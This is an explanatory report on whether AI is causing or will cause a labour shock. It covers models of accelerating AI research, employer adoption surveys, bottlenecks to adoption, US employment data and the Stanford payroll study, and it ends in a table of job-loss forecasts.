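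Several companies can also cross the threshold together even if none has crossed it alone. Suppose that at each of two laboratories, an improvement worth 1 leads to further improvements worth 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, which copies it. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together would, because the total of 1.1 is greater than 1. An assessment of one company, such as METR's of Anthropic, could miss this.

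Burtsev simulates the effects of this feedback using invented values for its strength. Without feedback, broadly human-level AI arrives after 24 years, a figure he took roughly from expert surveys. In one simulation, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and drops back well before human-level AI arrives, yet the wait shortens to 13 years. In another, it never reaches 1, and the wait still shortens by almost three years. The simulations show that a temporary speed-up can have lasting effects and that even weak feedback brings later capabilities forward, but their dates are not forecasts.

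### How many AI researchers, and how good

The models by Burtsev and by Cunningham and colleagues have closely related thresholds, and both treat capability as a single quantity. Tadepalli divides it in two. He uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. In many earlier models, enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford.

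Tadepalli finds that acceleration sustains itself only if the returns to efficiency and to capability are both above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress then depends on the people who do the rest. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the company must spread the same amount of compute across them, leaving less for each.

He estimates the return to capability at 3.45 by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's suite. On those tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He puts the return to efficiency at only 1.07, because AI output per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

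The margin is far too small to reassure either side. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from the range of published estimates, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The 95 percent interval for the return on efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and this was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Better data on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed standard would therefore help settle the question more than better data on anything else in the model.

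His estimate for capability is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. METR found AI models useless at designing evaluations of AI systems, apparently because this takes judgement, regardless of the task's length. His model also leaves out experimental compute, which may be the tightest constraint on research, and the possibility that AI will become much better than people at choosing what to research, which would speed research up.

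The two papers test different things, so Tadepalli's 49 percent share is not necessarily more alarming than the verdict of Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop has recently been strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli works out whether it would eventually become strong enough if AI kept taking over research tasks and getting cheaper at past rates. The loop could easily be too weak in 2026 and become strong enough some years later.

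### Better at AI research, but not at most paid work

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research matters for employment only if it improves AI at other work. The acceleration needs only narrow capabilities, so it could continue while the broad capabilities that most employers pay for lag behind.

Suppose AI research accelerates, so that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and the fourth six weeks. Suppose also that each doubling does half as much for broad capability as the one before, adding 4 points, then 2, 1 and 0.5 on some scale of usefulness in ordinary jobs. Because each doubling also takes half as long, broad capability rises at a constant 4 points a year, and an insurer that tracked only how well AI handled its claims would see no acceleration.

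Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The fastest gains would come in software, mathematics, games and other fields where a computer can check the answer, with perhaps some breakthroughs in computational chemistry. Programmers could then suddenly lose work while most other office staff saw only gradual change. That might be a severe crisis for programmers, but it would not be a labour shock across many occupations.

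The gap might arise because practical skills depend on data that better algorithms do not provide. AI can write many programming exercises for itself and check its answers. It is harder for AI to produce a realistic record of how an experienced clerk deals with an angry customer whose paperwork is incomplete, or to judge whether its own attempt would have satisfied the customer.

Narrow progress in AI research could still produce a discovery that makes models more useful in many occupations at once. An AI system searching only for ways to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep updating themselves while in use. A model with that ability could learn an office's habits from corrections, as a new employee does.

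## How quickly employers adopt AI and change staffing

Many employers now use AI for something, but few people use it at work every day, and very few employers have cut jobs mainly because of it. How fast employers seem to be adopting AI depends heavily on the question asked. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues note in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

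### What the surveys ask

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until 17 November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The question now covers any business function. Poleg, who charts the survey, keeps the old and new figures separate so that readers don't mistake the jump between them for growth in AI use.

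About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the survey question's old wording, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). TechInformed reports that the share under the new wording was 18 percent around the start of 2026 and just over 21 percent in the second quarter, so adoption rose by about three percentage points over those months.

The Census figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the figure rises from 18 to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI. In a survey of individuals cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025.

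Other surveys differ in whom they cover and the level of AI use they count. Yotzov and colleagues questioned executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, asked companies whether they were scaling up agents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) surveyed employed people in the eurozone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*.

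| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 9%, mid-2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | US firms using AI in any business function | just over 21%, spring 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | firms using AI, according to executives | 69%, winter 2025–26 |
| McKinsey | companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents | 40%, August 2026 |
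| OECD | adults using AI for work every day | below 10%, December 2026 report |
| ECB | employed people using AI at work every day | about 18%, August 2026 |

The 69 percent figure includes very light use. The executives who answered used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

McKinsey's survey found more large companies scaling agents than a year earlier, when only 27 percent were. But the share of all respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This suggests that the benefits were not reaching many more companies, though the extra agents could still have raised profits at companies that already benefited.

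### Whether employers that use AI cut staff

In the OECD's 2026 survey of more than 8,000 employers, 39 percent of those using AI had added staff over the previous year and 11 percent had cut staff, according to Коммерсантъ's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). Among employers not using AI, 12 percent had cut staff.

Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that, among employers that use AI and had cut staff, 9 percent said AI played a main role in the decision and another 24 percent said it played a minor role. The 9 percent amounts to about 1 percent of all employers using AI.

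These results are evidence against a wave of AI layoffs so far, but they don't show that AI creates jobs. A growing company has more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire, so it may do both without one causing the other. The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* reports that firms that used AI frequently were more likely to hire than occasional users, but firms that used it mainly to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more.

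Surveys that ask directly about AI's effect on staffing give slightly more negative results. *AI impact on employment 2026*, a report for S&P Global by De Lima, Johnston and Malin, found that the share of businesses that had reduced staff because of AI in the previous year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had increased staff because of it. Only 24 percent of businesses named lower headcount as a goal for AI, while 64 percent named more efficient processes.

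Employers seem to predict their use of AI better than its effect on their staffing. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, which was almost exactly right. But 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's previous survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and only 14 percent reported this year that it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). An executive's plan to cut jobs is therefore weak evidence that the cuts will happen on time.

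### What AI companies' revenue adds

OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025. It was near $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

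If these reports are right, OpenAI's sales more than tripled in under a year, while the share of American firms using AI rose by about a sixth. Sales could have grown faster than adoption because existing customers are using much more AI. An agent that works on a program for hours needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, and the customer pays more for it.

AI companies' revenue is good evidence that customers want AI, but it doesn't measure how much labour AI replaces. Some of it comes from consumers, and some from other technology companies that build products on the models. Revenue from ordinary employers is also hard to interpret. If employers paid $2,000 a year for AI to do each clerk's whole job, $1 billion of annual revenue would correspond to 500,000 lost jobs, but if they paid the same price for a tool that clerks used while keeping their jobs, it would correspond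 to no lost jobs.

### Why output lags behind individual speed

Software developers have adopted AI earlier and more fully than most workers, so their output gives some idea of what employers might gain from it in other occupations. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes into the product.

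MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or products that had not yet come out, and some may have been worth little.

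A bottleneck in reviewing can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company has ten people who write software changes and five who review them. Each writer produces 10 changes a month and each reviewer can check 26, so the reviewers have time to spare. AI then raises each writer's output by 180 percent, to 28 changes a month.

| Arrangement | Changes written | Review capacity | Changes released |
|---|---|---|---|
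| Before AI: 10 writers, 5 reviewers | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| With AI: 10 writers, 5 reviewers | 280 | 130 | 130 |
| With AI: 7 writers, 8 reviewers | 196 | 208 | 196 |
| With AI: 5 writers, 5 reviewers | 140 | 130 | 130 |

If nobody changes jobs, releases rise by 30 percent and unreviewed code piles up. Making the writers another ten times faster would not increase releases. If three writers learn to review, releases almost double and nobody has to leave. But the company could instead keep its five reviewers, cut five writer jobs and still release 130 changes.

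A bottleneck limits what the company gains from AI but doesn't necessarily protect jobs. It protects the reviewers, whose time is now scarce, but the company no longer needs half the writers unless it retrains them. Slow growth in output is therefore poor evidence that employers will keep their staff.

### What delays employers, and whether better AI would help

Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may still do AI research after AI can do it as well and as cheaply, because of regulation or slow adoption. A claims department may keep its staff for the same reasons. More capable AI would remove some causes of delay, but others depend on people and institutions.

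**Checking.** In the ECB's survey, workers who used AI but got no more done most often blamed the time needed to check and correct its output. An employer saves money by checking every result as long as

**error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of a check**

Suppose a check costs an insurer $5 of a clerk's time and an error that slips through costs $400. Checking every claim then pays only while the error rate is above 1.25 percent. If AI improved enough to cut the error rate from 5 percent to 2 percent, the insurer would still check every claim, but a further cut to 1 percent could make most checks unnecessary. Checking could therefore stop being an obstacle quite suddenly as AI improves.

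The insurer would first have to measure the error rate on its own claims. If it checked 1,000 and found 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so it would need to check several thousand more before it could safely stop.

A more accurate model causes fewer losses, but a contract, court ruling or law still has to determine whether the insurer or the software company pays for them. A software company may be more willing to accept liability once errors are rare, so more capable models help indirectly. They help much less where the law requires a person to sign.

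Many companies still use ready-made AI tools for isolated tasks, according to the OECD. Connecting AI to old databases takes programming, which better models can increasingly do, and an agent that can use software through the screen, as a clerk does, may not need a special connection. But AI can't recover records that nobody kept, and someone still has to give it permission to see customers' medical files. De Lima and colleagues report that businesses judged only 37 percent of their AI initiatives from the past year to be live and delivering value. They attribute the difficulties to trust, data and skills.

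**Reorganising work.** In the software example, the company almost doubled its releases only after three writers became reviewers. A model can suggest such a change and help train people for it, but managers still have to agree who loses staff, what the new jobs pay and what happens if the plan fails. More capable AI probably speeds up reorganisation less than it does other parts of adoption, though a new company can avoid much of this work by building around AI from the start.

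**The cost of a completed task.** A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Suppose an employer pays for an AI attempt and a check, then has a person do the task from scratch whenever the AI fails. This saves money only if

**success rate > (cost of attempt + cost of check) ÷ cost of a person doing the task**

If an AI attempt costs $4, checking it costs $6 and having a person do the task costs $30, AI has to succeed more than a third of the time to save money. If a better model costs $16 per attempt, it has to succeed more than 73 percent of the time. More capable AI therefore removes this cost obstacle only if its success rate rises enough to justify its price, while falling prices can remove it without any gain in capability.

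These delays don't stop employers from cutting staff before the AI works. The employment law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, Hürriyet Daily News reports. 28 percent said their companies had made job cuts connected with AI they were using or expected to use, up from 13 percent a year earlier. The survey may overstate how common these cuts are, because people who deal with employment lawyers may be unusually likely to work at companies making them. According to a Brookings analysis, chief executives also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI for a hiring freeze sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

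### How staffing can shrink without layoffs

Employers can reduce staff most easily by not replacing people who leave. Among employers in the OECD survey who attributed staff cuts at least partly to AI, 38 percent had only paused hiring, 28 percent had only dismissed people and 31 percent had done both. These percentages come from a small group, which would number only about 300 even if all of the roughly 8,000 employers surveyed used AI.

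*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish payroll records to compare firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11 percent relative to the other firms, after adjusting for each firm's earlier employment trend. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more.

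Large adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved jobs out of the occupations most exposed to AI. The study does not establish that AI caused either change, since managers may adopt AI and hold back hiring as part of the same plan.

Leaving vacancies unfilled can shrink a workforce quickly. About 2.1 percent of American employees quit in October 2026. If an employer's staff quit at that rate every month and it replaced nobody, it would lose 22 percent of them in a year without dismissing anyone. If many employers did this at once, people would have fewer jobs to move to and would quit less often. At half the quit rate, an employer would lose about 12 percent in a year.

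Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but contract terminations have fallen too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms.

Cutting graduate hiring reduces a company's workforce only slightly at first, but it removes a large share of the openings for beginners. If a company with 5,000 staff takes on 60 graduates instead of 100, its workforce is less than 1 percent smaller than planned, but there are 40 percent fewer places for graduates. In a survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, reported by Gizmodo, 43 percent of chief executives said they were looking to reduce junior roles over the next year or two, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

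Experienced applicants may lose openings as well. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a French study in which job vacancies grew less in occupations exposed to AI, whether the work required several years' experience or almost none. The study covers vacancies of all kinds and can't separate AI's effect from those of other causes.

An employer can also use AI to do work it used to buy from another company. If an insurer replaces a call centre contractor with AI, it lays off none of its own staff and may even hire a few people to run the AI. The call centre, perhaps in another country, may have to dismiss 200 people. A survey of both companies' AI use and staffing might record the insurer as an AI user that was growing, and the call centre as a non-user that was cutting jobs because it had lost a customer.

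## What employment data show so far

At the end of 2026 the United States had few layoffs, falling unemployment and more vacancies than a year earlier, so no labour shock was under way. But young people were finding it harder to get jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The latest American figures

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, from 4.1 percent in October and 4.5 percent a year earlier. First-time claims for unemployment benefits had just dropped to their lowest level in more than 57 years.

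November's loss of 6,000 jobs is less alarming than it looks. Economists estimate that the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month, and perhaps none, to keep up with the working-age population. It needed more than 150,000 in 2024, but since then more people have retired and the government has restricted immigration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains that a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the reported loss could be a modest gain. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

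Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier. Even if that whole decline were jobless people who had given up, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November.

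Hiring looks weaker than other employment data. Employers hired 100,000 fewer people in October than in September, though they advertised more vacancies. The Los Angeles Times article *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) describes a "low-fire, low-hire" market, in which people with jobs are mostly secure while newcomers and the unemployed struggle to find work. Unemployment in October was 7.5 percent among people aged 20 to 24, against 3.4 percent among those 25 and over. Young people nearly always have a higher rate, and theirs has moved between 7.1 and 8.0 percent since June with no clear trend.

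Office workers as a group are doing well. In October the unemployment rate was 2.1 percent for managers and professionals and 3.7 percent for office and administrative staff, compared with 5.5 percent in service occupations such as cleaning and catering. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information sector was the main exception, with 6.4 percent unemployment and a loss of about 33,000 jobs from August to October. However, the occupational rates are based on unemployed people's last jobs, so they exclude graduates who have never worked.

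AI also creates jobs while companies build the data centres to run it. Hindustan Times reports that spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. Factories and construction firms, which cut jobs in 2025, added almost 200,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Some of those gains come from data centres and could make job losses in other industries harder to see in the national total.

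### The white-collar jobs that employers never filled

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November report for Axios, describes an attempt to count jobs that employers never filled. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that Gina Raimondo helped found, projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

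White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for nearly half of the gap between white-collar employment and its earlier trend. The rest of the gap is projected growth that did not happen, which is a doubtful measure of AI's effect. The labour force now grows more slowly than it did before the pandemic, so white-collar employment would probably have dropped below the trend even without AI.

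The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend line, but it began only about five months after ChatGPT came out, before many employers could have reorganised around AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements fit an AI explanation somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

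### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment growth by age.

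| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | up 4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | up 11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | down 2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up 10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Their best-known figure is a 19 percent shortfall in employment among young people in exposed occupations. Employment in this group stands at 89 percent of its November 2022 level, but would stand at 110 percent if it had grown like that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

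The 19 percent figure is a gap between employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose an area has 100 young claims clerks and 100 young care workers. If insurers hire ten fewer clerks and those ten people become care workers, the 90 remaining clerks are 18 percent fewer than the 110 care workers, though nobody is out of work. Still, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell slightly while employment in every older group grew, so not everyone who missed out on an exposed job found another at these firms.

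The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay has not diverged in the same way. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to do tasks for them. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a graduate brings to a first job, while experienced staff rely more on what they learned in practice.

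Earlier versions of the study led with a different measure, which compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. This helps separate the effects of AI from other problems at a firm. If a software company loses its largest customer and stops hiring, for example, employment falls at a firm full of exposed workers, and a comparison across the whole economy could make this look like an effect of AI. Comparing the company's programmers with its less exposed staff would largely avoid that error, because the hiring freeze affects both groups.

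By the within-firm measure, young workers in exposed jobs were 13 percent behind in data to July 2025 and 16 percent behind in data to September. By the simpler measure, they were 15 percent behind in July 2025 and 19 percent behind in June 2026. The 13 and 19 percent figures come from different measures, so comparing them does not show how much the gap has grown. Switching to the simpler measure also removes some of the study's protection against error. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, reports that the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation.

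The ADP sample does not represent the whole country. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and job titles are missing for about 30 percent of it, though the researchers fill in some from a worker's other records. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. This difference is greatest in education, health care and public administration, and part of it comes from recent Census Bureau revisions to one survey. According to a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

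### Whether something other than AI explains the gap

Critics challenged the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If AI caused the deterioration in exposed jobs, that deterioration should have begun after employers had AI to use. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds that it began earlier. The paper uses monthly unemployment insurance claims and employment figures to estimate the risk that someone in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In the quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off.

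Frank and colleagues think interest rates explain most of this. The Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the gap in risk between exposed and other occupations moved with them. Risk for exposed workers shows a large extra rise after ChatGPT if interest rates are ignored, but the extra rise is no longer statistically significant once the calculation lets rates affect exposed occupations differently.

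Unemployment claims are a poor test of the Stanford result, though, because they come from people who have lost a job and qualify for benefits, while the Stanford gap concerns young people who were not hired. Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Students who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs, and the difference again appeared before ChatGPT. This is stronger evidence against blaming AI than the claims data, because it concerns the same kind of worker as the Stanford result.

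Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence came before generative AI, particularly around the pandemic. But they say the relative position of exposed occupations had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall was not just the reversal of an earlier boom. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. They add that they would not expect interest rates alone to hurt young workers most in the occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

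The two studies cover partly different years. The unemployment claims end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job records in December 2024, so neither study covers the first half of 2026. Something other than AI very probably started the decline, and AI may have taken over as a cause later. The next year of data may not show whether it did, because economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December 2026. If it does, rates and AI use will be rising together, and their effects will be hard to separate.

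Remote work is another possible explanation, which Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler have studied. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Firms whose staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners, and so prefer experienced workers. That would produce the same pattern by age and occupation even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work, and the gap persisted.

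Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the Stanford researchers compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a fall in demand for graduates that is unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that graduates bring, adjusting for education removes some of AI's own effect. The gap would shrink in both cases, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

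Frank and colleagues used millions of course outlines to measure how much of a student's education covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more of this material had shorter job searches, and they earned more in their first job if they entered an occupation highly exposed to AI. This suggests that AI has not made such an education worthless, but the comparison leaves out graduates who did not find a job within three years.

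An analysis by Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in the job market for beginners. This is still compatible with the Stanford gap, because unemployment figures don't include graduates who wanted to be programmers but took jobs in shops, or those who went back to university and stopped looking for work.

### Tracking the tasks people give to AI

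Most of these studies rank occupations by what AI could do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, proposed a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. The measure gives more weight to uses in which Claude does the task itself than to uses in which it helps a person do it. If AI could speed up 60 percent of the tasks in each of two occupations, but people used it for half of those tasks in one and almost none in the other, observed exposure would be higher for the first occupation, while the older scores would be the same for both.

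Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI since late 2022, and only tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in these workers' occupations. In July 2026 McCrory still saw no significant effect on the American labour market, despite his chief executive's warnings.

Observed exposure is based on use by one company's customers, so it can miss occupations whose workers mainly use ChatGPT or an assistant built into their office software. A record of someone asking Claude to draft a letter also does not show whether the employer now needs fewer people to write letters. Frank and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure based on Claude use and again found that the rise in unemployment risk began before ChatGPT's release.

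Other research has found little effect on pay or total employment. Frank and colleagues cite a Danish study in which nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, with no measurable effect on earnings. They also cite an American survey that found slightly higher wages where workers used more generative AI, and no fall in employment or vacancies in occupations exposed to AI.

### Counts of jobs lost to AI

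Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts they announced. Companies may carry out announced cuts slowly or abandon them. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons, which Frank and colleagues call "AI washing". But the count misses jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

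Goldman Sachs estimates that 208,000 layoffs have been attributed to AI since 2023. This is roughly 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 percent of all layoffs and discharges in a typical month. Like Challenger's figure, the count depends on who attributed the layoffs to AI, and it omits any that nobody connected with AI.

Goldman Sachs has also estimated AI's net drag on employment at 16,000 jobs a month. This is a different kind of number. It compares actual job growth with an estimate of what growth would have been without AI, so it can include people whom employers never hired, and it subtracts any jobs that AI created. With total payrolls of 159.3 million in October 2026, the drag over a year comes to

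**16,000 × 12 ÷ 159.3 million ≈ 0.12% of payrolls**

Without the drag, employers would have added about 102,000 jobs a month in the first ten months of 2026 instead of 86,000. During and after the 2007–2009 recession, payrolls fell by more than 6 percent in about two years, a rate roughly 25 times as large as the drag.

The estimated drag on employment is about three times the rate of layoffs attributed to AI, which is plausible if AI mostly reduces hiring. But nobody can observe an economy without AI, so the estimate depends on the comparison used to approximate one. If exposed occupations would have grown more slowly anyway because of interest rates, some of the 16,000 missing jobs would be due to those rates.

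### What the data can and cannot detect

Official figures would reveal a large shock quickly. In the spring of 2009 payrolls fell by more than half a million jobs a month, about four times the change needed for statistical significance. A loss on that scale in 2026 would have been obvious within a month or two, and weekly unemployment claims would have risen even sooner. The data therefore rule out, with some confidence, a labour shock already in progress.

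A drag of 16,000 jobs a month is far too small to see in the same figures, since it is about an eighth of the smallest change that counts as significant. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimates for September and October, it removed 78,000 jobs, about as many as the estimated drag would remove in five months. Averaging over a longer period reduces this kind of error, and once a year the Bureau corrects its totals with nearly complete tax records. But even a perfect count would not show whether AI was the cause. Lower immigration and earlier retirement have cut the number of new jobs the economy needs each month by more than 100,000 since 2024, which is several times AI's estimated effect.

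Serious job losses in a small group can barely change total employment. People aged 20 to 24 hold about 9 percent of American jobs, so if a tenth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by less than 1 percent. Payroll records like ADP's are much better for finding such a loss because they show age and occupation for millions of workers, but they can't show what young people who weren't hired did instead.

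The payroll figures largely leave out the self-employed, such as freelance illustrators and translators, whose work AI agents can increasingly do. The government's household survey includes them, but a change in employment must be about 650,000 to be statistically significant. Neither survey would record job losses at an overseas call centre serving an American insurer. A clerk who loses a good job and takes a worse one still counts as employed in every total.

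New models also take time to affect employment. The Stanford data end in June 2026, when many employers were still working with models bought the year before, so the strongest systems of autumn 2026 could hardly have affected the figures. Employers might already be hiring less because they expect better AI, in which case the figures would partly reflect models that do not yet exist. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that makes this less likely. When researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do, the employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

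A small effect on employment today is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do, because the effect may not grow in proportion to capability. For example, an insurer that checks every claim its AI processes may save little until errors become rare enough for it to stop most of its checking. Payroll figures from before then would not show whether job cuts were coming, because they would look the same if AI never became that accurate.

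As an illustration, suppose the drag of 16,000 jobs a month kept doubling. After three doublings it would be 128,000 a month, enough to stand out in a single month's payroll figures. After two more it would be 512,000, close to the losses of spring 2009. Governments would have two years to respond between those two points if the drag doubled every year, but only eight months if it doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons have recently done. No evidence suggests that job losses follow time horizons, but if they did, the trend would be clear in official statistics only after most of the time to prepare had passed.

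## Forecasts of the size and date of job losses

Forecasts of how many Americans will lose work to AI range from almost nobody to more than in the 2007–2009 recession. They are hard to compare because they count different things over different periods. Korinek, Jones and colleagues calculate the unemployment rate at the start of 2030 in three scenarios (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for Anthropic, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimates how many people will have to leave their jobs over ten years (reported in IBTimes UK, *'AI Labor Disruption'*, 2026). Acemoglu estimates the net loss of jobs over five years (reported in IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*, 2026).

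The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 economists, among others, about what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. They mainly forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast | Period | Quantity | AI capability or use assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, modest | to January 2030 | 3.9% unemployment | AI does 4% of tasks |
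| Anthropic, substantial | to January 2030 | 4.6% unemployment | AI does 12% of tasks |
| Anthropic, extreme | to January 2030 | 11.9% unemployment, 17.9% among knowledge workers | AI does 30% of tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | ten years | 9% of workers displaced, about 15 million people | AI eventually raises productivity by 15% |
| Acemoglu | five years | net loss of less than 2–4% of jobs | his 2025 model has AI affect 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
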